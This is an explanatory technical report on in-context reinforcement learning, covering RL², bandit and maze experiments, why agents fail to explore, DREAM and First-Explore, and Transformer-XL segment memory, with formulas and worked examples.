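# In-context reinforcement learning: how agents learn new tasks from their own history without weight updates

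## What it means to learn without changing the weights

An agent doing in-context reinforcement learning improves at a task through trial and error while the weights of its neural network, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. Before choosing each action, the network reads its context, a record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards that changes as the agent acts. Such an agent may wander through an unfamiliar maze on its first attempt and walk straight to the exit on its second.

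*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the name to Laskin and colleagues in 2023 and the idea to 2016, when Duan, Schulman and colleagues built a recurrent network that carries its memory across attempts (*RL²*). Researchers have since found the same behaviour in walking robots, in agents in simulated 3D worlds, and in language models that learn from their own attempts.

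### Tasks, rewards and what the agent cannot see

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment step by step. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image or a position, and picks an action. The environment answers with a new observation and a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent has seen into probabilities over actions. An episode is one attempt, from a reset of the environment to its end, and the return is the sum of the rewards in it, usually with later rewards counting for less:

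$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1.$$

A task specifies how the environment responds to actions, which outcomes earn reward, and where an attempt begins. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) uses a racing game as an example. The agent observes the screen, controls steering, speed and braking, and earns a reward of 1 for crossing the finish line. The later the car finishes, the more the discount γ reduces that reward. Making the track more slippery creates a new task from the same family, with the same controls and screen but a different response in the bends.

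A driver who doesn't know how slippery the track is has to find out by driving before they can choose the right speed. An unknown task is therefore a problem of hidden information. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this by defining the true state as a pair, the identity of the task and the current state within it, of which the agent observes only the second. Since the same observation can require different driving on wet and dry tracks, a policy that uses only the present observation will generally fall short. The best policy depends on the history, or on a summary of it that keeps everything relevant to the choice.

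One such summary is a probability for every candidate task. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, give the rule for computing it, which in simpler notation is

$$P(m \mid C) \;\propto\; P(m) \times \prod_{t} P(r_t,\, o_{t+1} \mid m,\, o_t,\, a_t).$$

The formula multiplies how common each task m is by how well m predicts the outcome of each step t in the context C. A trained network need not store these probabilities explicitly, though Run and Ding argue that successful behaviour requires some computation with the same effect. The formula also shows why the network needs past rewards as inputs. If the agent does not know what earns reward, those rewards are evidence about which task it faces.

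### Two time scales

The ability comes from a slow process called meta-training. Training software draws a task at random, lets the agent spend several episodes on it, adjusts the weights in a way that would have raised the total reward over all those episodes, and then repeats the process with another task. In Duan and colleagues' scheme, the agent's memory carries over between episodes and resets with each new task. If the tasks call for different behaviour, a fixed solution to one is of little use on the next, so the weights come to encode a way of learning what each task requires.

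With θ for the weights and H for the number of episodes per task, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[\,\sum_{e=K+1}^{H} G^{(e)}\right].$$

Here K is the number of early episodes whose reward does not count. Beck and colleagues point out that the choice of K affects the agent's behaviour, because the agent can take risks in episodes that do not count but has to collect reward from the first step when K = 0.

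During deployment the weights stay fixed, and only the context and the activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes from its input) change. Beck and colleagues call this fast adaptation the inner loop and the slow meta-training that sets the weights the outer loop. Their example is a robot cook that must work in a new kitchen in every home, with pots in different cupboards. Meta-training on many kitchens takes far more data than training in one, but it only has to be done once. A learning procedure fitted to the training kitchens may also work poorly in others.

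Papers use "episode" and "trial" in opposite ways. Duan and colleagues and *ReLIC* (Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) call one attempt an "episode" and the series of attempts a "trial". *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) and *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) use the words the other way round. Here an episode is always one attempt. A lifetime, a word Beck and colleagues also use, is all the episodes an agent spends on one task while keeping its memory from one episode to the next.

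### How a network holds its past

A recurrent network keeps a single vector of fixed size, the hidden state. At each step it combines the old vector with the newest observation, action and reward to make the next one:

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1},\, o_t,\, a_{t-1},\, r_{t-1}).$$

The function f is the same at every step and takes the same amount of computation each time. Any information that isn't stored in the vector is lost.

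An attention layer keeps a separate entry for each step, with a key that works like a label and a value that holds the contents. The current step produces a query. The layer compares the query with all the keys, turns the matches into proportions that add up to one, and returns the values mixed in those proportions. A transformer is a network built by stacking these layers. With full attention, each step can read every earlier step in the context directly.

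A recurrent network has to compress each step as it arrives, before it is clear whether that step will matter. Attention instead keeps the steps and selects among them when they are needed, but the computation this takes grows with the square of the sequence's length. In the robot control that Liu and colleagues study, five seconds of walking already take up hundreds of entries in the sequence.

### A goal in a corridor

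In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of seven cells, numbered 1 to 7, and starts every episode in cell 4. A goal lies in one of the other six cells and stays there for a lifetime of three episodes. The agent sees only the number of its current cell. Reaching the goal earns a reward and ends the episode, and every step carries a small penalty, so shorter routes score better.

Suppose the goal is in cell 6. In the first episode the agent doesn't know this, so it searches. It walks left through cells 3, 2 and 1, finds nothing, turns around, and reaches cell 6 on its eighth step. The environment then puts it back in cell 4, where the observation is the same as at the start of the first episode and doesn't show that the goal is to the right. But if the agent remembers that the reward came in cell 6, it can get there in two steps in both the second and third episodes, for a total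 of 12 steps over its lifetime. An agent that lost its memory at each reset and repeated the same search would need 24.

The agent also needs some memory within the first episode, because it passes through cell 3 twice, heading left and then right, and the observation is the same both times. Single-episode attention, which covers only the steps of the current episode, is enough for that. At the start of the second episode, the agent has access to the goal's location only through cross-episode attention or a hidden state that is not cleared at the reset.

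Remembering an unsuccessful episode is also useful. If each episode is limited to five steps, the first ends in cell 3 with no reward, but the agent has learned that the goal is not in cells 1 to 3. Each of the six possible cells started with a 1/6 probability of containing the goal, and cells 5 to 7 now have a probability of 1/3 each. An agent that remembers this goes right in the second episode and finds the goal.

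Researchers use larger versions of the same problem. *VariBAD* (2019) uses a 5×5 grid with a hidden goal and lifetimes of four episodes. The best strategy is to explore until the agent finds the goal, then return to it after every reset. Dark Room, a common test used in *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025), has a 10×10 grid, and the agent again sees only its own cell.

### Neither fine-tuning nor copying

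Fine-tuning also lets an agent improve at a new task, but by changing the weights. The best-known such method is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which trains a starting set of weights so that a few updates produce a large improvement on a new task. After some practice on that task, the weights are updated with a step such as $\theta' = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J$, and the agent then acts with θ′. An in-context learner acts with $\pi_\theta(a \mid o, C)$, where θ stays fixed and only the context C grows.

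Imitation is harder to separate from in-context reinforcement learning, because it also leaves the weights unchanged. Some agents receive recordings of an expert at the start and imitate them. Moeini and colleagues note that these methods need expert recordings at deployment and cannot use the agent's own poor attempts. Their survey still counts them because it defines reinforcement learning broadly enough to include imitation. In the narrower sense of learning by trial and error, the agent must gather the evidence itself.

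Starting with an empty context is therefore the cleaner test. *Vintix II* (2026) compared agents that started with an empty context and with demonstrations on 46 held-out tasks in ten domains. The agent without demonstrations matched the one with them in eight domains and did worse in the other two, both suites of robotic manipulation tasks.

### Measuring the gain

Researchers measure this ability by freezing the weights, giving the agent tasks from outside the training set, and plotting its average score against the episode number. Many papers call the first-episode score zero-shot performance. The increase from that score to those in later episodes is the in-context gain. In the corridor, the best search takes an average of 5 steps in the first episode across the six possible goals, and walking directly to the goal takes an average of 2 steps in each later episode.

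An agent can score high in its first episode without improving in later ones. If the goal had been in the same cell throughout meta-training, an agent could walk straight to it from its first step and never improve, because its weights would already encode the location. The Adaptive Agents Team reports first-episode score and later improvement separately for its agent AdA. AdA's first-episode score equalled that of an agent trained with only one episode per lifetime, and with more episodes AdA improved on over 80% of the test tasks. This improvement is the evidence that AdA learns at deployment.

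LocoFormer shows the opposite pattern. On ten robots absent from its training, its average progress towards a target was 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, and five seconds of practice beforehand raised that to 0.98. A policy trained on the target robot itself reached 0.99, so there was little room to improve. The gain was larger on TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, where progress rose from 0.87 to 0.96. The initial average of 0.96 also partly reflects learning during the test, since Liu and colleagues find that the policy adapts to a new body within seconds. A curve with one point per episode cannot show this learning because it happens within the first episode.

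The first-episode score can also fall as the gain rises, because exploring gives up reward. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, saw a hint of this in language models trained on three-episode lifetimes. Larger models did best in the third episode, while first-episode success improved little and could drop in the largest. Regret is one measure that covers the whole lifetime. It is the gap between what the best policy for the task would earn across all episodes and what the agent actually earned. In the corridor, a good learner loses three steps on average in the first episode and none later, while a forgetful one loses an average of three in every episode.

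An agent can score well on new tasks without using its context. Run and Ding propose a direct check, which is to pair the same observation with two different contexts and see whether the action changes as it should. For example, an agent in cell 4 should go right if its context records a reward in cell 6, but left if the recorded reward is in cell 2.

A benchmark may not test memory even if it varies a hidden parameter. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, describe a grid world with a hidden wind. An agent crossing the open floor drifts downwind, so its position alone reveals the wind. They calculated how much knowing the wind would improve a prediction of the next state. The benefit, measured in log loss, was 0.871 when averaged evenly over the interior of the grid, but only about 0.08 at the places a randomly moving agent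 reached. When they moved the agent to a random position every ten steps, the benefit rose to 0.411.

### What "unseen task" can mean

Everything above depends on the test tasks being new, but papers call tasks "unseen" whether they differ from the training tasks slightly or substantially. The smallest change is a new value of something that already varied in training. *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* trains on 80 of the Dark Room's 100 possible goal cells and tests on the other 20. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests on held-out target speeds within the training range, and treats these tests as easier than its others, in which obstacles and goals are arranged differently than in training.

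An agent has more to learn when the layout is new. Elawady and colleagues put their agent in houses it has never entered, where it has to learn the floor plan and the positions of small objects. LocoFormer changes the agent's body. A task can also combine familiar parts in a new way. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) trained a model on single mechanisms of a grid world and tested it on pairs. Its accuracy rose from 31.6% without context to 69.3% with 256 examples, although this model predicts outcomes and does not choose actions.

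Tasks with a new kind of goal are the furthest from those the agent trained on. *Meta-World* (2019), a benchmark of 50 tasks for a robot arm, distinguishes parametric from non-parametric variation. Reaching for a puck in a new place is parametric variation, because a few numbers describe the change. Going from reaching for a puck to opening a window is non-parametric, because changing such numbers can't turn one task into the other. The benchmark's ML1 test varies positions within one task, while ML45 trains on 45 tasks and tests on five others. *Meta-World+* (2025) finds that current methods struggle less with ML1 than with ML45, and says future benchmarks should fill the gap between the two settings.

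A benchmark's name is not enough to tell which of these a result concerns. *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2022), citing the difficulty of ML45, uses a simplified version that scores agents on the 45 training tasks. Benchmarks also differ in how much there is to remember. In the set-up that *METTA* (2026) describes, ML1 hides the goal's coordinates, so the agent has to work them out over several episodes, much as in the corridor. In ML45 the agent can see the coordinates, and the objects may move between episodes. Mainly the kind of task and how it behaves carry over, and an agent may be able to work out much of that within a single episode.

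## RL²: a recurrent network that carries its memory across episodes

In RL², a recurrent network keeps its hidden state when an episode resets, so the agent can use what it learned in earlier episodes. Duan and colleagues at Berkeley and OpenAI described the method in 2016. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind developed almost the same design in parallel and described it in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016). The name refers to learning on two time scales. A slow reinforcement learning algorithm trains the weights, and the trained network acts as a fast one. Hoppmann and Scholz count RL² as the first landmark among meta-learners that adapt through memory. According to *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), a recurrent policy is still the default choice for such problems.

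### One step of the loop

Besides the observation, the previous action and its reward, the network receives a termination flag d, which is 1 if that action ended the episode and 0 otherwise. It updates its hidden state as in the previous section, and a final layer turns the result into probabilities over actions:

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1},\, o_t,\, a_{t-1},\, r_{t-1},\, d_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t).$$

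The first step of a lifetime has no previous action or reward, so the network gets placeholder values. Duan and colleagues used a gated recurrent unit for f. This unit blends the old vector with a newly computed candidate, and learned gates set the proportions for each entry, so an entry can keep its value over many steps.

In the corridor from the previous section, suppose the agent stands in cell 5, steps right and reaches the goal in cell 6. The network's next input is "cell 4", "right", the reward, and a flag of 1. The flag marks the jump to cell 4 as a reset. Without it, the input would look like a step to the right that ended one cell to the left. The training software clears the hidden state only between tasks, so whatever the network stored about cell 6 is still there when it picks the first action of the second episode. Duan and colleagues also tried networks that cleared part of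 the hidden state at every reset, and found no improvement over keeping all of it.

### Why summed reward leads to exploration

RL² maximises the expected reward over the whole lifetime. With H episodes of T steps each, Beck and colleagues write the objective as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[\,\sum_{t=0}^{HT} \gamma^{t} r_t\right].$$

This is the general objective from the previous section with K = 0, so every episode counts. The discount also continues across episode resets. The formula includes no bonus for curiosity or for visiting new places, so if the agent explores, it does so because exploring raises the sum.

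A choice between two arms of a slot machine shows how that can happen. Arm A pays 1 with probability 0.6. Arm B pays 1 either every time or never, with equal odds, and the agent doesn't know which. If the agent has a single pull, A is better, at 0.6 against 0.5. If it has ten, always pulling A earns 6.0 on average. Suppose it tries B first, stays with B if B pays, and otherwise switches to A for the remaining nine pulls. It then earns

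$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2} \times (0 + 9 \times 0.6) \;=\; 5 + 2.7 \;=\; 7.7.$$

On average, the first pull of B loses 0.1 compared with pulling A and gains 1.8 over the other nine pulls. With n pulls, trying B first earns 0.8n − 0.3 against 0.6n for always pulling A, so it is already ahead at two pulls. An agent without memory can't follow this plan because it wouldn't know on the second pull what B paid on the first, so the best it can do is pull A every time.

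Training finds such plans by assigning credit across resets. In the simplest form of the method, the weights move in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\,\left(R_t - b_t\right)\right],$$

where R_t is the discounted reward from step t to the end of the lifetime and b_t is a prediction of that reward. Actions that led to more reward than predicted become more likely. Because R_t includes later episodes, a detour in the first episode gets credit for a short route in the second. Duan and colleagues used a version of this method, trust region policy optimization, that limits how much any one update can change the policy.

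*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) proposed three conditions for this kind of exploration: an environment with recurring structure, an agent with memory, and training that credits earlier actions for later rewards over a long enough span. In its bandit and grid-world experiments, agents trained only to maximise reward sought out information when recurring structure and memory were both present.

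### Bandits, and where the bottleneck lay

Duan and colleagues first tested RL² on multi-armed bandits, larger versions of the two-arm problem. Each of the k arms gives a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and unknown to the agent. Each pull is a one-step episode.

Statisticians have studied this problem for decades, so RL² could be compared with strong algorithms. The Gittins index gives each arm a score, and always pulling the arm with the highest score is optimal when play goes on forever and later rewards count for less. UCB1 takes each arm's average payout and adds a bonus for arms with few pulls. Thompson sampling draws a payout probability for each arm from a distribution updated with the results so far, then pulls the arm with the highest draw. Duan and colleagues gave the Gittins index and Thompson sampling the true distribution of the arms,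 and tuned every method that had adjustable settings. The table shows the average total reward over 1,000 new bandits for six of their nine set-ups.

| Arms | Pulls | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 10 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
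| 10 | 500 | 249.0 | 429.5 | 437.1 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With 10 pulls, RL² matches or slightly beats the best algorithms. Duan and colleagues point out that most of the older algorithms are designed for the long run, which leaves a little room to beat them when there are few pulls. RL² falls clearly behind only in the hardest case, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, where it collects about 5% less reward than the Gittins index.

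The gap could have arisen because the hidden state couldn't hold enough information about 50 arms, or because training never found weights that would have let the network play well. To find out which, Duan and colleagues recorded the choices prescribed by the Gittins index on bandit problems and trained the same architecture to copy them by supervised learning, which supplies a correct answer at every step. On new bandits, the trained copy scored as well as the Gittins index. The architecture can therefore play at that level, and the gap came from the reinforcement learning that set its weights.

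The discount factor may have been part of the problem. Duan and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99, which gives a reward 100 steps away about 37% of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away less than 1%. An agent whose objective depends mostly on the next hundred pulls gains less from searching through 50 arms. The supervised test also did not cover much longer lifetimes, and Duan and colleagues expected that extremely long ones might need a better architecture as well.

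### Random decision problems and mazes

In a bandit, an action affects only the reward. For a harder test, Duan and colleagues randomly generated small worlds with ten states and five actions, where the current state and the chosen action determined both the average reward and the probability of moving to each state. Each episode lasted ten steps. They again compared RL² with specialised algorithms, including one that extends Thompson sampling to whole environments and an optimistic variant of that algorithm.

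With 10 episodes per world, RL² earned a total reward of 156.2, against 150.2 for the best specialised algorithm. At 50 episodes RL² still led, by 936.1 to 930.7. At 100 episodes it earned 1913.7, behind the optimistic variant at 1973.9 and three other specialised algorithms. Ten episodes give an agent only 100 steps in a world with 50 combinations of state and action, far too few to learn how the whole world works. Duan and colleagues think RL² did well there because it was trained for exactly that many episodes, so it learned to stop exploring early and use what it had found. They took the reversal in longer lifetimes as another sign that the slow algorithm was not training the network well.

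The third test was a first-person maze in an environment based on the video game Doom. The agent had to find a target using only camera images. It earned 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.04 for each step and a small amount for each collision with a wall. Training used 1,000 small mazes with two episodes in each, and testing used 1,000 others. Successful paths averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, about a quarter fewer. The agent reached the target over 99% of the time even in the first episode, so nearly all the in-context improvement was in speed.

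In 91.7% of the small mazes, the second path was no longer than the first. In the others, the agent sometimes seemed to forget where the target was and searched again. When Duan and colleagues let it continue beyond the two episodes used in training, it stopped improving, and by the fifth episode the average path was back up to 43.9 steps. In larger mazes, which it had never trained on, the average path fell from 180.1 steps in the first episode to 151.8 in the second, and the second path was no longer than the first in only 71.4% of mazes. All these figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly between runs that started from different random weights.

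### The parallel work at DeepMind

Wang and colleagues also fed the previous action and reward to a similar recurrent network, an LSTM (long short-term memory), but trained it with a different algorithm. They use "episode" for the whole stretch spent on one task, which this report calls a lifetime. On two-armed bandits with 100 pulls, their agent had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB but higher regret than the Gittins index. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training settings. When they removed the previous reward from the inputs, the agent did no better than chance.

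Duan and colleagues had mostly drawn their tasks at random with little structure, while Wang and colleagues focused more on tasks with a hidden pattern that an agent could learn to exploit. In one set of bandits, the two arms' probabilities always added up to 1, so a pull of either arm was evidence about both. Agents trained on such pairs did about as well on them as the Gittins index, and better than agents trained on unrelated arms. But their performance on unrelated arms suffered, because the learned procedure is efficient only when it can rely on the training tasks' structure. Beck and colleagues name this dependence as the main drawback of RL² compared with MAML, whose weight updates can, under some conditions, still improve performance on a task unlike any in training.

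To do well in another of their bandits, the agent must give up immediate reward for information. The bandit has eleven arms and lasts five pulls. Among the first ten arms, nine give a reward of 1 and the target gives 5. The eleventh arm gives a tenth of the target's number, so a reward of 0.2 means that arm 2 is the target. On the first pull, this informative arm gives 0.55 on average, while any of the others gives 1.4. Trying the first ten arms one by one until the target turns up, then staying with it, earns 11 on average over the five pulls. The trained agent instead learned to pull the informative arm first and then the target four times, a strategy that earns 20.55 on average.

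The learned procedure can also differ from the algorithm that trained it. Wang and colleagues built bandits whose payout probabilities changed during a lifetime, quickly in some and slowly in others. They fitted a simple learning rule to the agent's choices and found that its effective learning rate was higher when payouts changed quickly. The weights were frozen throughout, so this adjustment happened in the hidden state.

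They also tested the method with images, in a task that the psychologist Harry Harlow had given to monkeys in 1949. Two unfamiliar pictures appear side by side. One earns a reward and the other a penalty for the whole lifetime, whichever side they are on. The agent has to guess at first, but from the second choice on, a well-trained agent always picked the rewarded picture, even though it had never seen either picture in training. With the best settings, only 43% of random starting points led to this top performance with a two-layer network, and 26% with a single layer.

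### When exploring costs too much at first

These results show that summed reward can teach an agent to explore, but the two-arm example shows why it sometimes fails to. The figure of 7.7 assumes that the agent uses what it learns from B perfectly, which an untrained network doesn't do. If the agent makes the right choice on each later pull with probability q, then trying B first earns 3.2 + 4.5q on average. An agent that guesses (q = 0.5) would earn 5.45, less than the 6.0 from always pulling A. Trying B first gives a higher average only when q is above about 0.62. Until then, training pushes the agent away from B, and if it stops pulling B altogether, it can't practise using the result.

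Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, argue that RL² and its successors get stuck in this way however long they train. They built a ten-armed bandit in which the first arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and the others have unknown mean rewards centred on zero. Over 100 pulls, Thompson sampling scored 123.3. RL² scored 56.1, and agents from four of its five training runs pulled only the first arm, scoring exactly 50. When Norman and Clune lowered the first arm's reward to 0, RL²'s score doubled to 117.9, because the first arm no longer drew it away from exploring.

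They found the same pattern in a dark 9×9 grid with eight hidden objects, each worth between −4 and 2. The agent loses 1 on average when it first steps on an object. A third of the objects are good, and the agent gains 1 on average each time it returns to one. Stepping on an unknown object therefore increases its total reward only if it has more than three later episodes in which it reliably goes back to the good ones. Over ten episodes, RL² learned to stand nearly still and earned 0.2, as did VariBAD, a method that estimates the task explicitly. A bonus for visiting new states did not help, because the bonus was phased out during training and the agent again ended up mostly staying put, even when that training was ten times longer.

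This doesn't contradict the success with the informative arm, because there the agent needs very little skill before exploring increases its reward. Pulling ordinary arms at random earns a reward of 7 over five pulls. Starting with the informative arm does better once the agent finds the target on more than about 15% of its later pulls, and blind guessing already finds it on 10%. In both cases the best policy under the lifetime objective explores, but the cases differ in how skilled the agent must become before training rewards exploration.

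The simplest remedy is to stop counting the reward from early episodes, which means setting K above 0. Norman and Clune discuss E-RL², a variant of RL² that does this. Researchers who meta-train language-model agents to explore, as in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), can use the same method. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) includes it as an option for agents that search for information, and reports that it helps on a dataset that requires several rounds of search.

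Even when exploring carries no penalty, the agent still needs a signal for which exploration was useful. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*. A robot cook gains nothing from finding the ingredients until it can cook with them, and it can't learn to cook until it finds them. They prove that, in a simple tabular problem, RL² needs more samples than their own method, DREAM, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

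DREAM breaks the circle by giving the agent the answer during training. Every training task has an identity number μ, and an encoder turns it into a code z. The exploitation policy sees z and learns to earn reward with it, so it can practise without any exploration. A penalty on the information in z strips out details that don't help, such as the colour of the kitchen walls. A separate exploration policy then learns to recover z from experience. Its reward at each step is

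$$r^{\text{exp}}_t = \log q(z \mid \tau_{t+1}) - \log q(z \mid \tau_{t}) - c,$$

where τ_t is the exploration episode up to step t, q is a decoder that estimates z from it, and c is a small charge for taking time. A step earns reward if it makes the right code easier to guess. At deployment there is no identity number. The agent explores for one episode, the decoder turns that episode into a code, and the exploitation policy acts on the code.

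Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues compared DREAM with E-RL² and other methods on tasks with one exploration episode followed by one episode whose reward counted. In a cooking game with unmarked fridges, DREAM looked in every fridge and then went straight to the right ones. E-RL² only sometimes looked in them, and DREAM earned 3.8 times as much reward. In a 3D room, a sign behind a barrier gave the colour of the object to collect. Only DREAM learned to walk around the barrier and read the sign. The methods that learned exploration and exploitation together avoided all the objects, so as not to pick the wrong one. Reward in the exploration episode didn't count for E-RL² either, so reward lost while exploring can't explain its failure.

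Norman and Clune's First-Explore also separates exploring from exploiting but needs no identity numbers. It trains two policies that share most of one transformer. After each exploration episode, the exploit policy plays one episode with all the exploration so far in its context. If that episode beats the best earlier score, training makes the exploration that preceded it more likely. Training also makes exploit episodes more likely if they match or beat the best score. First-Explore combines the policies only after training, by testing how many exploration episodes to run before switching to exploiting to get the highest total. It earned 127.7 on the bandit where RL² earned 56.1, and 2.0 in the dark grid where RL² earned 0.2.

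Part of that lead has other causes. First-Explore differs from RL² in architecture and training algorithm, and it also beat RL² on the easier bandit, by 128.4 to 117.9. The drop in RL²'s own score between the two bandits is better evidence for Norman and Clune's diagnosis, because only the first arm's payout changed.

Both methods have drawbacks. DREAM needs to know during training which task it is in. Norman and Clune argue that it would struggle if every training environment were unique, since what it learns about one identity number doesn't help with a new one, but they did not test this. First-Explore plans its exploration only one episode ahead, so it can miss strategies that need several episodes of searching to succeed. It also ignores negative rewards while exploring, so a robot trained this way might do something dangerous in a real kitchen to see what happens. Norman and Clune suggest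 adding a separate penalty for unsafe actions when training the explore policy.

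## Transformer-XL memory: segments, caches and limits on attention

A recurrent agent can forget what it has learned, as when some of Duan and colleagues' maze agents searched again for a target they had already found. A transformer with full attention keeps every step, but attending to all of them takes more compute as the history grows. Transformer-XL, which Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019) designed for text, limits this compute by dividing the history into segments. Each step attends only to its own segment and a stored copy of the one before. Older information can reach the current step only indirectly, through the layers of the network. AdA and LocoFormer both use this kind of memory.

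### What a long history costs

Attention compares every step with every other, so a history of T steps needs a table of T × T scores. A robot that acts 50 times a second produces 250 steps in five seconds, which require 62,500 scores. In a minute it produces 3,000 steps, which require 9 million. Each layer of the network needs at least one such table, though about half of each table stays empty because an agent can only look back.

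Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (*Efficient Transformers*, 2020) note that memory limits matter more in training than in deployment, because training also has to compute gradients, the directions in which to change the weights. Deployment also takes less computation because the keys and values of past steps don't change, so the software can store them and compute only one new row of scores at each step.

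The simplest way to save computation is to cut the sequence into segments and process each one independently. Language models of the time did this with segments of a few hundred characters. Such a model can't use anything from before the current segment, and it has almost no history for the first few steps of each segment. Dai and colleagues call this second problem context fragmentation. They measured it on a dataset of shuffled sentences, where distant text doesn't help. Removing Transformer-XL's link between segments still raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 25.2 to 27.1.

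At test time, the older models avoided fragmentation by moving the segment forward one position for each prediction and recomputing all of it. When each prediction could draw on 3,800 characters, this was 1,874 times slower than Transformer-XL.

### Reading the previous segment from a cache

Transformer-XL stores the activations that each layer computed for the previous segment. Let s number the segments and n the layers, and let h hold one row of activations for each step in a segment. Layer n first joins the stored rows to the current ones:

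$$\tilde{h}^{\,n-1}_{s} = \left[\,\mathrm{SG}\!\left(h^{\,n-1}_{s-1}\right) \circ h^{\,n-1}_{s}\,\right].$$

The circle means that one block of rows follows the other. The layer then computes queries from the current segment only, and keys and values from both:

$$q^{n}_{s} = h^{\,n-1}_{s} W_q, \qquad k^{n}_{s} = \tilde{h}^{\,n-1}_{s} W_k, \qquad v^{n}_{s} = \tilde{h}^{\,n-1}_{s} W_v.$$

The rest is an ordinary transformer layer, which uses q, k and v to produce the new activations. A segment of L steps needs at most L × 2L scores, so a history of T steps needs about 2TL instead of T². For the minute of robot control, using segments of 128 steps reduces the number of scores from 9 million to about 770,000.

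SG stands for stop-gradient. Training works backwards through the calculation to find how each weight affected the result, and SG stops this process at the cache. The network can read the previous segment, but training treats what it reads as fixed numbers. This saves memory and computation, but the network gets no gradient for storing information in one segment for use in a later one. It has to learn to do so from cases where both steps fall in the same segment. Exploration can still get credit for rewards in later segments, because an action's return can include them.

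Reusing old activations also causes a problem with positions. A standard transformer gives each step a number for its place in the segment. Yang and Le (2019), in a blog post also called *Transformer-XL*, use segments of four as an example. After joining two of them, the positions are 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3, and the network can't tell an old step from a new one. Transformer-XL instead encodes the distance between two steps. The score of step i for an earlier step j is

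$$A_{ij} = q_i^{\top} k_j \;+\; q_i^{\top} W_R\, p_{i-j} \;+\; u^{\top} k_j \;+\; w^{\top} W_R\, p_{i-j},$$

where p is a fixed code for the distance i − j, and W_R, u and w come from training. The first term measures how well the contents match, and the second lets the current step prefer certain distances. The other two are the same for every query: one favours certain contents and the other certain distances.

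Because the model represents position only as the distance between words, the cache can be longer at test time than in training. Dai and colleagues trained with gradients that covered only 128 words, then increased the attention length to 640 words at test time.

### Four attention rules on one sequence

In the corridor from the first section, the goal is in cell 6. In the first episode the agent searches left, turns around and reaches the goal on step 8. Steps 9 and 10 are the second episode, in which the agent should walk right twice. Suppose each entry records the cell, the action and the reward that followed, and the network processes segments of three steps (1–3, 4–6, 7–9 and 10–12). The table shows which steps a single attention layer can read directly under each memory design, including the current step.

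| Attention rule | At step 9 | At step 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Current segment only | 7–9 | 10 |
| Current episode only | 9 | 9–10 |
| Current segment and one cached segment | 4–9 | 7–10 |
| Everything in the lifetime | 1–9 | 1–10 |

The evidence about the goal is in step 8. Under the first rule, the agent can read it at step 9 but not at step 10, because a new segment has begun. What the agent remembers therefore depends on segment boundaries that are unrelated to the task. With single-episode attention, the agent cannot read step 8 after the reset. The cached segment and full attention both keep step 8 available throughout the second episode. Full attention also includes steps 1 to 3, which would matter if the first episode had ended without success.

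A mask puts such a rule into effect. Before the scores become proportions, the mask replaces every forbidden score with minus infinity, which gives that step a weight of zero. All agents need one mask of this kind, because training software often packs experience into segments without regard to where a lifetime ends. A segment can then contain the last steps of one task and the first steps of the next. If the agent could read across that border, it might walk to cell 6 because the goal was there in the previous task. The mask therefore allows a score only if

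$$j \le i \quad\text{and}\quad \text{lifetime}(j) = \text{lifetime}(i).$$

It applies in every layer and to the cache, so information cannot cross the border indirectly either. Single-episode attention also requires both steps to belong to the same episode.

LocoFormer's attention mask blocks attention between different robots but allows it across resets of the same robot. Liu and colleagues write that attention does not cross "episode boundaries", but by "episode" they mean a robot's lifetime.

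### How far information can travel

A network with several layers can use information from earlier steps than any single layer can attend to. In the corridor, the first layer at step 10 attends to steps 7 to 10, and the second layer attends to the first layer's outputs for those steps. The network computed the outputs for steps 7 to 9 while steps 4 to 6 were in the cache, so those outputs may contain information about the cached steps. Two layers therefore reach back to step 4, and three layers reach back to step 1.

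Each layer adds one more segment. With N layers and segments of L steps, information can come from the current segment and the N segments before it, so

$$\text{maximum reach} = (N + 1) \times L.$$

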